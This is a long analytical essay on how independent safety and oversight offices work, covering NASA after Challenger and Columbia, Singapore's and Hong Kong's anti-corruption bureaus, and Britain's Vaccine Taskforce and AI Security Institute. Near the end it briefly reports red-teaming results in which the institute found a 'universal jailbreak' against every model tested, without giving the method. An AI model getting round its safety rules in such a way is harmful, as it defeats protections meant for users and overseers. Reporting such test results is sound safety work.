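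Managers outside Marshall had little chance of noticing the trend either. In 1983 the safety director at Johnson proposed cutting reporting requirements to streamline the system, and the Shuttle programme's managers agreed. Two years later an O-ring on another joint suffered unusually severe damage. This led to a formal "launch constraint" on the next six flights, meaning the problem was serious enough to justify not launching, but nobody told the managers above Marshall. The head of space flight at headquarters heard instead that testing the joints at higher pressure would reduce the damage. The commission concluded that the higher pressure was probably causing the damage by blowing holes in the putty that protected the O-rings.

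The commission believed a working safety organisation could have prevented the accident. This is plausible, because the trend had been visible for two years. But Thiokol's engineers had warned against launching in the cold, and managers overruled them. A safety engineer on the teleconference would probably have needed the power to hold the launch to prevent the accident.

### A safety office under the Administrator

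The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to the Administrator. It wanted the office to have "direct authority" over safety throughout NASA, enough staff, and no responsibility for any programme. *Fletcher Pledges NASA to Make Technical, Managerial Reforms* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that James Fletcher, the Administrator, would not say whether he would create the office. He created it that July.

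In its progress report on the reforms, NASA said it had hired George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to run the safety office and had abolished the chief engineer's office. Marshall and Kennedy moved their reliability and quality staff out of the engineering organisations, and each centre's safety director now reported to the head of the centre. NASA expected its safety workforce to grow by about 24 per cent in 1987 and 35 per cent in 1988. It was also setting up a way for employees and contractors to report a danger to an independent agent if their managers did not respond properly.

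NASA changed some of the recommendations as it carried them out. The commission wanted a new safety panel to report to the manager of the Shuttle programme, but GAO found that it reported to Rodney. NASA officials argued that this made the panel more independent, which seems right. Bryan O'Connor, an astronaut who would be NASA's safety chief by 2006, chaired the panel.

### How the office came to depend on the Shuttle programme

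The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the 1986 reform had never given Rodney's office the direct authority the commission wanted. The investigators had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA. The report described a headquarters office that set policy and gave advice while each programme organised its own safety work. The Shuttle programme manager, who was responsible for the Shuttle's overall safety, had a safety staff of one.

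The programmes also bought their safety services from the centres. GAO had warned in 1990 that the centres' safety offices got most of their money from the activities they oversaw, but NASA never centralised the funding. Suppose a safety engineer wants three months of tests to find out whether falling foam can break a Shuttle's wing. She has to ask a programme that already regards foam as a maintenance problem to pay for them. The programme manager can stop the tests without threatening her, just by declining to fund them. She then has only a suspicion to present at the next review, against a manager who has data.

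Staff cuts made this worse. In 1996 NASA began handing most Shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. NASA cut compulsory inspections by more than half, and many experienced engineers changed jobs.

At Johnson Space Center, one division chief represented the centre, the Shuttle programme and the headquarters safety office at critical points. Before each launch, he organised the review through which headquarters learned of safety concerns. His combined roles left him checking his own work, whereas Rickover had drawn power from each of his two posts.

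The headquarters office signed a certificate of readiness before each flight, but it had little basis for refusing because it could not do its own detailed analysis. In July 2002, six months before *Columbia*'s final launch, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation reported that NASA had no truly independent safety function that could halt a critical part of a mission. It suggested that such a function should hold one of three "keys" needed for a launch.

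### The requests for pictures of *Columbia*'s wing

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds into *Columbia*'s flight, a piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers reviewing the launch films noticed the strike the next day, but no camera showed the damage. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the engineers' chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager who knew how to request military images, to look into getting pictures of the wing in orbit.

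A second group, the Debris Assessment Team, estimated the damage with a program called Crater. Engineers had tested Crater on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the protective tiles. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage from small pieces, although nobody knew whether it would do the same for a piece 400 times larger. The damage estimate depended heavily on where the foam had struck, so the engineers wanted pictures.

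On Sunday 19 January Rodney Rocha, one of the team's leaders, e-mailed an engineering manager to ask whether the astronauts would inspect the wing, but he never got an answer. On Monday the team decided to seek images taken from the ground.

It was not clear whom the team should ask. Under NASA's procedures it should have become a "Tiger Team" with defined responsibilities, but it never did, according to NASA's case study of the accident (NASA, 2013). NASA managers later said that the team briefed an engineering support group, the Mission Evaluation Room, which passed anything important to the Mission Management Team, the managers running the flight.

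Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team. On 21 January, the team discussed the foam only after issues such as a leaking water separator and a jammed camera. Ham remarked that "there is not much we can do about it" during the flight. She was more interested in why NASA had judged earlier foam losses acceptable, because she needed that reasoning for the next launch. Her team met five times during the 16-day flight, although the rules required daily meetings.

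Ham told reporters that she had never received a formal request for images, according to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003). By her account in The New York Times (2003), she heard on 22 January that somebody wanted to request images and spent much of the day asking who it was. She said she even asked in the Mission Evaluation Room, where Rocha worked, but learned nothing. Rocha later regretted not speaking up at a meeting of Ham's team.

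Ham's account may well be accurate, but a manager who hears that somebody wants pictures can also ask whether they would be useful. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the programme's leaders spent at least as much time checking that people followed procedures as finding out why anyone wanted pictures.

Tim Furniss reported that the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, testified that bureaucracy had kept NASA from accepting an offer of images from the National Imagery and Mapping Agency. An official's account published by SpaceRef adds that the mapping agency had asked NASA how urgent the matter was. Ham's team had already decided that the foam was not a danger. NASA therefore had to call the problem urgent to get the images that the engineers needed to show that it was.

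The board counted three separate requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. The managers declined to ask for images. The engineers took 40 minutes to present their assessment in the Mission Evaluation Room, but it took up only three minutes of Ham's meeting. On 1 February, *Columbia* broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere.

During Columbia's last flight, safety staff were present on the Debris Assessment Team, in the Mission Evaluation Room and on the Mission Management Team. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were "largely silent", which it blamed on their lack of resources and expertise independent of the Shuttle programme. NASA had corrected the most obvious fault of 1986 by including safety staff in the meetings, but they had little to contribute.

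Nobody knows whether pictures would have saved the crew. The managers had decided that a rescue was impossible without studying one.

### Technical authority and the right to appeal

The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority, modelled partly on Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would set the Shuttle's technical standards, be the only body that could grant waivers, and verify that each flight was ready. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct command of the Shuttle's safety staff.

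Under the board's plan, the authority's engineers, who would have no schedule to meet, would also decide what counted as an anomaly. In October 2002, three months before *Columbia*'s last launch, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster on another Shuttle. The first recommendation was to classify this as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had always done when that foam came off. The programme's managers, who had a tight schedule to meet, instead ordered a study due after the next launch.

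The board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks the Air Force's rockets before launch. The board credited these checks with much of the difference between the Air Force's launch failure rate of 2.9 per cent and the commercial rate of 14.6 per cent. But military and commercial launches may differ in other ways, so the figures don't establish how much of the difference was due to the checks. The board warned that extra layers of protection can complicate an organisation and cause failures of their own.

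Gehman wanted Congress and the White House to enforce the changes. "I don't believe we should just trust NASA," he said, according to Government Executive's *Investigators say NASA culture partly to blame for shuttle explosion* (2003). NASA's Administrator, Sean O'Keefe, promised to comply with every recommendation.

NASA made three changes that bear on the silence of 2003:

- The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which opened in 2003, carries out its own tests and analyses, so safety officials can check a programme's figures.
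- Technical authorities get their pay from outside the programmes they oversee.
- A formal dissent procedure allows an engineer who disagrees with a decision to appeal it through successive levels of management, as far as the Administrator.

Of the board's proposals, NASA changed the technical authority most. It first gave the authority to the chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists across the agency. Under Michael Griffin, who became Administrator in 2005, NASA moved much of it to the field centres and divided it among engineering, safety and medical officials. This kept the authority close to people who knew the hardware, but it also returned power to the centres, where the programmes' own engineers work.

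NASA did not fully carry out some of the other recommendations either. An independent task group judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15 that the board wanted finished before the next flight, according to BTW Media. According to a status report published by SpaceRef, however, NASA had endorsed the board's whole list without first weighing it against the other dangers it was tracking, and so could not be sure it was spending its limited money where it would reduce the most risk.

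### Griffin overrules two objections

In 2005, the first Shuttle to fly after the *Columbia* accident shed a large piece of foam from its external tank. NASA removed more foam from the tank before the next flight, STS-121, and planned to launch *Discovery* on that flight on 1 July 2006. The main remaining worry was the ice-frost ramps, the foam coverings on more than 30 brackets that held pipes and cables to the tank.

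Engineers believed that no piece larger than 0.2 pounds would come off the ramps, but they could not prove it. Spaceflight Now reported that NASA tested a new design in a wind tunnel and a large chunk blew off, while the old design shed very little. According to SpaceNews, the engineers were divided, and in April Griffin decided that *Discovery* would fly with the old ramps and NASA would look for a better design to introduce within several flights.

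At the June review of the flight, O'Connor, by then the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, voted against launching. Propulsion engineers from three NASA centres also objected, writing that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program", according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006).

The flight certificate contained a printed statement that the signer agreed with the launch. Spaceflight Now reported that O'Connor and Scolese crossed it out and wrote that they were "no go" because NASA might lose the vehicle. Scolese added that he did not intend to appeal, because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the Shuttle. NASA was preparing a second Shuttle that could rescue them.

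After the review, NASA (2006) quoted a joint statement in which the two men said they believed the crew could return safely. They still thought NASA should redesign the ramps first. Harwood (2006) reported in *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* that they did not oppose the launch. Their position was therefore milder than two "no go" votes suggest, and John Shannon, a Shuttle manager, argued that the press had mischaracterised it slightly. Spaceflight Now quoted him as saying that almost everyone wanted to change the ramps, but almost everyone also understood the case for flying once Griffin went through the numbers. Shannon was defending his superior, but Scolese's refusal to appeal gives his account some support.

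Griffin thought the engineers had rated the risk too high. He also had to complete the station before the Shuttles retired in 2010, and told the Los Angeles Times that keeping to such a schedule "is what you pay us for as taxpayers" (*NASA Chief Betting on Safe Shuttle Liftoff*). A delay would have left less time for the remaining flights and perhaps put more pressure on each one. Wind tunnel tests had also shown that a hasty redesign could make the ramps worse.

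The objectors could reply that pressure to complete the station had also influenced the managers before *Columbia*. The rescue plan would work only if NASA noticed the damage and could safely launch the second Shuttle, presumably with a tank that had the same ramps.

*Discovery* launched on 4 July and landed safely, but this says little about who was right. Harwood (2006), in *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks*, explained that the engineers had rated a catastrophe as "probable" over the 17 flights left in the programme, not on this one. Suppose that "probable" meant a 50 per cent chance over 17 flights with equal and independent risks. If the chance on each flight is *q*, then

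(1 − *q*)^17 = 0.5, so *q* ≈ 0.04.

*Discovery*'s safe return was only weak evidence against the engineers' estimate. The shuttle had about a 96 per cent chance of returning safely if they were right, and a 99 per cent chance if the true risk was only 1 per cent. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely before the flight should still have given the engineers' estimate about a 49 per cent chance afterwards, since 0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.99) ≈ 0.49. The later flights don't provide a clean test either, because NASA kept working on the ramps.

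The procedure worked better than it had in 2003. Griffin knew who objected and why before he decided, and the objections were in writing under the objectors' names. Both officials had direct access to him, but neither could stop the launch alone. Griffin, who was responsible for the schedule as well as the crew, made the final decision.

### The Starliner investigation

NASA's most recent test of these arrangements was the flight of Starliner, a Boeing-built capsule that took astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station in June 2024. According to NASA, the mission should have lasted 8 to 14 days, but propulsion problems kept the capsule in orbit for 93. After studying flight data and running ground tests, NASA brought it back without a crew in September. The astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

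NASA appointed an independent team in February 2025 to investigate the technical, organisational and cultural causes of the problems on Boeing's Starliner test flight, and published the team's report a year later. ARY News' *Boeing Starliner test flight labeled top-level mishap by NASA* (2026) listed the main findings as hardware failures, gaps in the testing that qualified the capsule for flight, leadership mistakes and cultural breakdowns. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because the capsule temporarily lost manoeuvrability near the space station and because of the cost. The category also includes *Challenger* and *Columbia*, but that does not mean the consequences were comparable.

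According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026), the investigators blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as the hardware. Boeing built the capsule, but NASA had accepted it and put two astronauts on board. This raises doubts about the reforms made after *Columbia*, because NASA had technical authorities and a formal right to dissent throughout Starliner's development. Still, NASA handled the problem in orbit much better than it had in 2003, because it gathered evidence before deciding how to bring the astronauts home.

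The empty capsule landed safely in New Mexico, but that does not show NASA had been too cautious, just as *Discovery*'s safe return did not prove Griffin right. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* reported that NASA planned to change its leadership in response to the mishap. New leaders may listen more carefully to objections, but replacing them does not by itself give the safety staff more power to stop a flight.

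## Anti-corruption bureaus in Singapore and Hong Kong

In both Singapore and Hong Kong, the bureau that investigates corruption reports to the head of the government. Neither bureau can change another department's decisions, but each can arrest that department's officials. Reporting to the head of the government keeps ministers and police chiefs from giving the investigators orders. It also puts the investigators under someone whose colleagues, friends or family they may have to investigate.

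Singapore's constitution provides a way to take a matter to someone else when the head of government refuses to act or has a conflict of interest, but Hong Kong's bureau has no such route.

### Why Singapore's bureau is under the prime minister

Singapore's colonial government created the Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau (CPIB) in 1952. Until then a police branch had handled corruption, but it was ineffective and rife with corruption itself. The new bureau was independent of the police, and today it reports directly to the prime minister, so a police commander or another minister has no authority to stop an investigation.

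The CPIB is the only agency that may investigate offences under the Prevention of Corruption Act, in private business as well as in government. It registered 83 cases for investigation in 2022, of which 13 came from anonymous sources. Only four public officers went to court that year as a result of its work, according to *Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau case and the Public Service's Code of Conduct* (Chan, 2023), a reply to parliament by the minister in charge of the public service. The bureau sends its findings to the Attorney-General's Chambers, the government's prosecutors, who decide whether to prosecute and on what charges.

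### The route through the president

The CPIB does not need the prime minister's permission to investigate. It can go ahead unless he refuses consent or says he wants the investigation to stop (gov.sg, 2023). If he objects, Article 22G of the constitution lets the director continue if the president agrees, so the prime minister can delay an investigation but cannot end it alone.

Singapore's president is elected separately and does not run the government. According to the Singapore Government's *White Paper on the Review of Specific Aspects of the Elected Presidency* (2016), the government proposed direct elections in 1988 because it wanted a president with the mandate and moral authority to disagree with it about the country's financial assets and the integrity of its public services. The president can also refuse to approve the appointment or removal of the CPIB's director, which makes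 it harder for a prime minister to replace a director who is about to use Article 22G.

This second route is better than the one at Naval Reactors, where the director can go from one secretary to another, but both work for the same president. An AI office would need a similar second route if its chief executive had a personal stake in the decision.

No director is known to have used Article 22G. Chan told parliament in August 2023 that Singapore had "never had a Prime Minister who has impeded CPIB's work", and if that is right, no director had needed it. The article may still have discouraged refusals, because a prime minister gains little from refusing a request that the president can then grant. But there would also be no known cases if directors avoided making requests they expected the prime minister to refuse. The route works only if the director is willing to defy the prime minister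 and the president is willing to support the director.

### The Iswaran case

S. Iswaran was Singapore's transport minister and oversaw the country's Formula One race. Ong Beng Seng, a billionaire hotelier, owned most of the company that staged the race. In December 2022 Iswaran flew to Doha on Ong's private jet as his guest.

According to the High Court's judgment in *Public Prosecutor v S Iswaran* (Hoong, 2024), the bureau learned of the trip on about 17 May 2023, when officers investigating a separate matter came across the flight's passenger list. Ong's associates told him about this the next day, and he telephoned Iswaran. Iswaran asked Ong to have the company bill him, and on about 25 May he paid S$5,700 for his flight home.

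The prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, first heard about Iswaran from the bureau on 29 May, by his account in Lee (2023), in *Ministerial Statement by PM Lee Hsien Loong on the CPIB investigation*. The warning to Iswaran had thus come from Ong's circle before the prime minister knew. The case then moved quickly:

- On 5 July the director told Lee that he needed to interview Iswaran and asked for his agreement to open a formal investigation.
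- Lee agreed on 6 July.
- On 11 July the bureau arrested Iswaran and Ong, then released both on bail.
- On 12 July it announced that Iswaran was helping with an investigation, and Lee put him on leave.
- On 14 July, after Ong's company had disclosed his arrest, the bureau confirmed both arrests.

The director did not have to ask Lee, and the bureau's officers had already been following the lead for seven weeks when he did. Chan explained that he asked because the case concerned a cabinet minister. Asking gave Lee a chance to refuse that the law did not require, but it also made it hard for anyone in the cabinet to complain later that the bureau had gone too far.

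The opposition leader, Pritam Singh, told parliament that there had been much "public disquiet" about how news of the arrest came out (Mothership, 2023). Earlier in the same sitting, Chan had said that such decisions were for the bureau to make and that it had wanted to hear Iswaran's side before confirming the arrest. A difficulty that got less attention is that when an anti-corruption office keeps the chief executive informed, the people around him may also learn about an investigation into one of their colleagues. Deputy Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in a doorstop interview that he too had been kept informed since May (Wong, 2023).

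Prosecutors filed 27 charges in January 2024 and eight more in March. They said Iswaran had taken gifts worth about S$384,000 from Ong, including flights and tickets to the race, shows and football matches. The other gifts, worth about S$19,000, included whisky, wine, golf clubs and a folding bicycle. They came from Lum Kok Seng, whose construction company had a contract with a transport agency under Iswaran.

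Two of the original charges were for corruption and alleged that Ong's gifts were an inducement to advance his business. On 24 September, the day set for the trial, prosecutors replaced them with charges under section 165 of the Penal Code, which forbids officials to take valuables from people whose business is connected with their official work. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that the gifts were an inducement. They cited "litigation risks" (Tay, 2024, *'Litigation risks', 'fair & just outcome' among considerations for amending Iswaran's corruption charges*). Both main parties to the transactions had an interest in denying corruption. Iswaran pleaded guilty to five charges and admitted the other 30.

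On 3 October Justice Vincent Hoong sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The Hindu's *Singapore High Court hands one year jail sentence to former Transport Minister* (2024) reported that the prosecution had asked for six to seven months. Four of the 12 months were for the S$5,700 payment, which the court treated as obstruction of justice because it made an investigation of the trip less likely.

An opposition member of parliament, Sylvia Lim, asked whether the corruption case had been weak. According to Mothership (2024), Chan answered that prosecutors regularly amend charges and that section 165 is still a corruption offence. But because the charges were amended, no court decided whether Ong had been paying for favours. The bureau could collect the evidence, but prosecutors decided which charges the judge would rule on.

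The case is good evidence that the bureau can pursue a serving minister without a public scandal forcing it to act. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Individuals Charged Under Section 165 of Penal Code* (2024) described it as only the second case against a minister to reach court in 58 years. The case did not test Article 22G, because Lee agreed to the investigation within a day.

### Cases closer to the prime minister

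In August 2023, an article on the East Asia Forum website argued that the CPIB was not independent because it reported only to the prime minister. The government replied that every agency has to be accountable to somebody and that the article had left out Article 22G. It also used a law against online falsehoods to make the website attach a correction notice.

The government was right that the prime minister does not make the final decision on an investigation. But the article had also raised two cases in which the question was who should investigate.

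The first, in 1996, concerned property that Lee Kuan Yew, a former prime minister, and his son Lee Hsien Loong, then deputy prime minister, had bought at a discount. The seller was Hotel Properties, the company which announced Ong's arrest in 2023. Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong looked into the purchases with his finance minister and a senior official of the financial regulator. The CPIB had received two anonymous complaints about how the company sold its properties, but passed them to the regulator because they did not allege corruption. The inquiry found nothing improper, and parliament debated the matter openly, but two of the three investigators were cabinet colleagues of the buyers.

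In the second case, two ministers who rented state-owned bungalows on Ridout Road asked Lee Hsien Loong in 2023 for an independent investigation. He gave it to the CPIB, which found no evidence of corruption. A senior minister also reviewed the matter and cleared them, and Lee had both reports published. The two ministers stayed at work during the investigation, whereas Iswaran had to go on leave. Chan said this was because Lee had no reason to suspect the two ministers, while the bureau itself had found the information about Iswaran.

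Lee's decisions in the Ridout Road case were defensible, and giving the case to the bureau was an improvement on 1996. But Article 22G applies when a prime minister refuses to let the bureau investigate. It does not help much when he gives the investigation to someone else or keeps a minister in office, because the director may have no refusal to appeal.

### Why Hong Kong took corruption cases away from the police

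Corruption was widespread in Hong Kong's police force, yet the force investigated its own officers for it until 1974. In 1973 Peter Godber, a chief superintendent, fled to Britain while the police anti-corruption office was investigating him. The Governor, Murray MacLehose, decided that the public would no longer trust the police with such cases, and the Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC) began work in February 1974.

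Section 5 of the *Independent Commission Against Corruption Ordinance* made the Commissioner subject to the Governor's orders and to nobody else's direction or control. This kept the police commissioner and the heads of other departments from interfering. It also meant that if the Governor told the commission to stop, the Commissioner had no other authority to turn to.

### The police protest and the amnesty of 1977

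In October 1977 ICAC arrested about 140 police officers on suspicion of corruption, according to Hong Kong Memory's *Violent clashes between police and ICAC personnel* (1977). Peters recounts in *The ICAC* that thousands of officers marched in protest, and that late that month a mob stormed ICAC's headquarters, fought with the staff and wrecked the offices. MacLehose and ICAC's Commissioner, Jack Cater, discussed with the commander of British forces whether to call out the troops.

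On 5 November, MacLehose announced a partial amnesty instead. Two days later, he repeated to the Hong Kong Legislative Council (1977) that ICAC would "not normally act on complaints or evidence" about offences committed before 1 January 1977. The amnesty did not cover people whom ICAC had already interviewed and confronted with an allegation, people with a warrant against them, or people who had left Hong Kong. It also excluded "heinous" crimes, and MacLehose kept the right to decide which crimes those were.

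ICAC records that it ended 83 investigations at once and that 55 people in the Fruit Market case escaped prosecution. Members of the public wrote and phoned to urge it to carry on.

British officials gave two explanations for the amnesty. A summary in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Disturbances by police in Hong Kong 1977* (1977) attributes it to the danger that the police might stop doing their duties. But the answers that officials prepared for questions about it, in the same file, emphasise Cater's assurance that no major organised corruption syndicates remained in the police. The first explanation is more convincing because it fits the timing and because the investigations that ICAC dropped included some into syndicates, though these may not have been police syndicates or may no longer have been active.

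The amnesty was only a partial surrender. It covered most past offences by police officers, but ICAC could still investigate any bribe taken since January. On 7 November the Legislative Council also gave the police commissioner the power to dismiss officers summarily, which strengthened his position against further protests. But the police had also won more supervision of ICAC, as the Governor's Security Committee had decided to set up a committee to monitor it and investigate complaints against it.

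MacLehose had no known personal interest in the dropped cases, and he had created the office he was now restricting. He restricted it because he was afraid of losing the police. A second route would probably not have changed the result, because the obvious person to appeal to was his superior in London, and the British government fully supported him. Such a route is more useful against a chief executive who is protecting himself or a friend than against one who believes enforcing the law will cause a greater disaster.

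It is hard to say whether he was right. By 1979 the police were repairing their reputation, according to Peters, and ICAC had survived. The amnesty may have helped by letting officers with something to hide cooperate with the new rules. Public support, ICAC's remaining powers and the threat of dismissal may also account for much of the improvement. The amnesty also let some guilty officers keep their jobs and their money.

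### Investigating Hong Kong's own leader

The Commissioner took orders from the Governor until Britain handed Hong Kong back to China in 1997, and now takes them from the Chief Executive, who heads the government. The law also requires the Commissioner to investigate anyone suspected of a bribery offence, and the Hong Kong Government has confirmed that this includes the Chief Executive. Section 5 therefore puts the Commissioner under the orders of someone the Commissioner may have a duty to investigate.

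Two legal safeguards reduce this problem. A court has held that section 5 does not give the Chief Executive unlimited power to direct the Commissioner, and Hong Kong's constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees ICAC's independence. But neither safeguard establishes whom the Commissioner can ask for help if he receives an improper order. He might have to resist it and hope that a court would later agree with him.

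ICAC cannot decide to prosecute anyone either, because the Department of Justice controls prosecutions. ICAC also needs a court's approval to use some of its powers. It presents these arrangements as protecting the public from an overzealous investigator, and they do. But they also let officials outside the bureau stop a good case, and the head of the Department of Justice is a member of the Chief Executive's government.

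### What the record can prove

International surveys of perceived corruption regularly place Singapore among the cleanest countries and Hong Kong not far behind, though they mostly measure what business people and experts believe. The bureaus may have helped reduce corruption, especially in Hong Kong, where the police changed so much after 1974. But both places also have strict bribery laws, capable courts and well-paid officials, any of which could reduce corruption without a bureau that reports to the top.

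Case counts are even harder to interpret. The CPIB's 83 new cases in 2022 could mean that there was little corruption to find or that the bureau missed most of it. Conviction counts are also hard to interpret, because prosecutors choose which cases to bring and, as with Iswaran, which offence to prove. The 1977 amnesty immediately reduced the number of open ICAC investigations without reducing corruption.

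Critics argue that both bureaus depend on the restraint of the people in power. Singapore's defenders point to its record of investigating politicians. Lee listed four earlier corruption cases against politicians, in 1966, 1975, 1979 and 1986, all while Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister. One was against a serving cabinet minister, Teh Cheang Wan, who killed himself during the investigation. These cases show that prime ministers have repeatedly let the bureau pursue members of their own political circle, even though this did the governing party some harm. But allowing such investigations is itself the restraint that critics say the system depends on. A better test would be a case in which a prime minister refused to allow an investigation and the president overruled him, and Singapore has not had one.

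## Government AI offices in Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute can test new models and warn the prime minister about them, but it has no legal power over the companies that built them. The Cyberspace Administration of China can keep an AI service off the market. It can also lead other ministries, because it doubles as the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping.

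The British institute grew out of a small taskforce that the government set up in 2023 and modelled on the one that had bought the country's vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### The Vaccine Taskforce

The government created the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 inside the business department. Its first officials knew little about the drug industry. On 5 May the health secretary asked Kate Bingham, who had invested in new drugs for 30 years, to become its chair. In her statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Bingham recalled that she accepted the next day on several conditions, including a clear mandate, a direct reporting line to Prime Minister Boris Johnson and a dedicated budget. She also asked to stay within the business department and to get rapid decisions.

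Bingham explained the reporting line when she gave evidence in person to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The business and health departments were at odds, and she expected ministers and officials to interfere unless she had the prime minister's authority.

She seldom used her direct line to Johnson. "I did not, in truth, have a great deal of interaction with him," she wrote. She sent him occasional text messages and spoke to the business secretary, Alok Sharma, most weekends. But she described Johnson's personal support as consistent and strong. Departments that knew about that support had less reason to obstruct her, which may be why she needed so little of his time.

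Bingham needed approval for the money for every vaccine deal from a panel of four ministers, from the health and business departments, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. The panel spared the taskforce from having to persuade each department in turn. Research Professional News' *Government had to change rules and establish ministerial panel* reported that the government had changed its rules so that it could approve such large sums. In July 2020 the Treasury agreed to a programme costing £5.2 billion.

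The programme was a gamble. According to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023), the taskforce thought any one vaccine had a 5 to 10 per cent chance of proving safe and effective, so it ordered seven. If the seven chances were independent, the probability that at least one vaccine would work was

1 − 0.95^7 ≈ 0.30 at the lower estimate, and 1 − 0.90^7 ≈ 0.52 at the higher one.

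The chances were not really independent, because most of the vaccines targeted the same protein on the virus. Even on the hopeful estimate, the government was spending billions of pounds for about an even chance of success. Few officials would take such a risk without knowing that the prime minister wanted them to.

The taskforce had outline agreements for all seven vaccines by mid-November 2020. On 8 December Britain became the first country to give people the Pfizer vaccine outside a trial. COVAX, an international scheme for buying vaccines jointly, was slower to sign contracts. British regulators eventually approved all seven vaccines, but by September 2022 the country had used only four and had cut or cancelled several orders.

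The government estimates that Covid-19 vaccines saved 123,100 lives in England. The National Audit Office called the programme successful, as did the inquiry's chair, Hallett, in *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*. But Britain would have bought some vaccines without the taskforce, so it can't be credited with all the lives saved. The taskforce probably contributed speed and a wider choice of vaccines.

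Bingham's position also made it less clear who was responsible for her. When the taskforce's spending on public relations caused a row in 2020, an MP asked whether Sharma or the prime minister would be held to account, according to The Independent. Sharma replied that the taskforce sat in his department and that a senior official had delegated authority over the spending. This was formally correct, since Sharma, as business secretary, answered to parliament for the taskforce, but Bingham reported to the prime minister.

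The Vaccine Taskforce closed in September 2022, and its work on vaccine supply went to the UK Health Security Agency. In a paper the inquiry has since published, the taskforce had recommended a permanent National Vaccines Agency because it doubted that anyone could match its pace in normal times.

### What early access bought the AI taskforce

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large AI models that developers adapt to many uses. The government openly based it on the Vaccine Taskforce. The new taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary.

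Access to Sunak brought the taskforce money and recruits. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) report in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that it had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, including some of the best AI safety experts in the world. The American institute, which began in the same month as Britain's, had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

Sunak's interest also helped Britain get AI companies to cooperate. In June 2023 he announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research, though they had no legal duty to do so. In November he hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

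The AI taskforce was in a much weaker bargaining position than the Vaccine Taskforce. Bingham's team had billions of pounds to spend, so a drug company that cooperated could expect a large order. Hogarth's team was asking companies to share valuable products before release, and could offer free testing, expertise and the prime minister's goodwill in return. Companies had good reason to accept, because the testers might find faults their own staff had missed, but that reason is weaker when a company is hurrying to release a model before its rivals.

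### An institute without legal powers

The AI Safety Institute became part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Araujo and colleagues found that, like the American and Japanese institutes that followed its example, it had no regulatory powers. They also reported that some analysts were concerned that working closely with companies might make the institutes less impartial.

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, told technology executives that the planned bill would also make the institute an arm's-length body (Jackson, *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, 2025). That would have given it more distance from ministers. More than a year after the election, a Labour contributor complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence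 regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that the government had not introduced the bill.

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute began to focus on dangers such as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that its work was rooted in partnerships with the leading AI companies.

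On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute therefore belonged to a department that wanted business from a company whose models the institute tested. This gave ministers a reason to avoid a quarrel with the company, though it did not necessarily affect any test result.

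The partnerships produced some results. In December 2025 the institute published a report on two years of testing. Its researchers took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, an improvement of roughly 40 times. They still found a way round the protections of every system they tested. The institute had been working with the companies on their safeguards, so it probably deserves some of the credit, but the companies also had commercial reasons to improve them. The report deliberately made no policy recommendations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

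### Moving closer to the prime minister

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and broke up the technology department. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), Burnham also created a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, containing an AI Taskforce supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI. Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (The Straits Times, *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*).

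Hogarth, by then the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when the government reorganises them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

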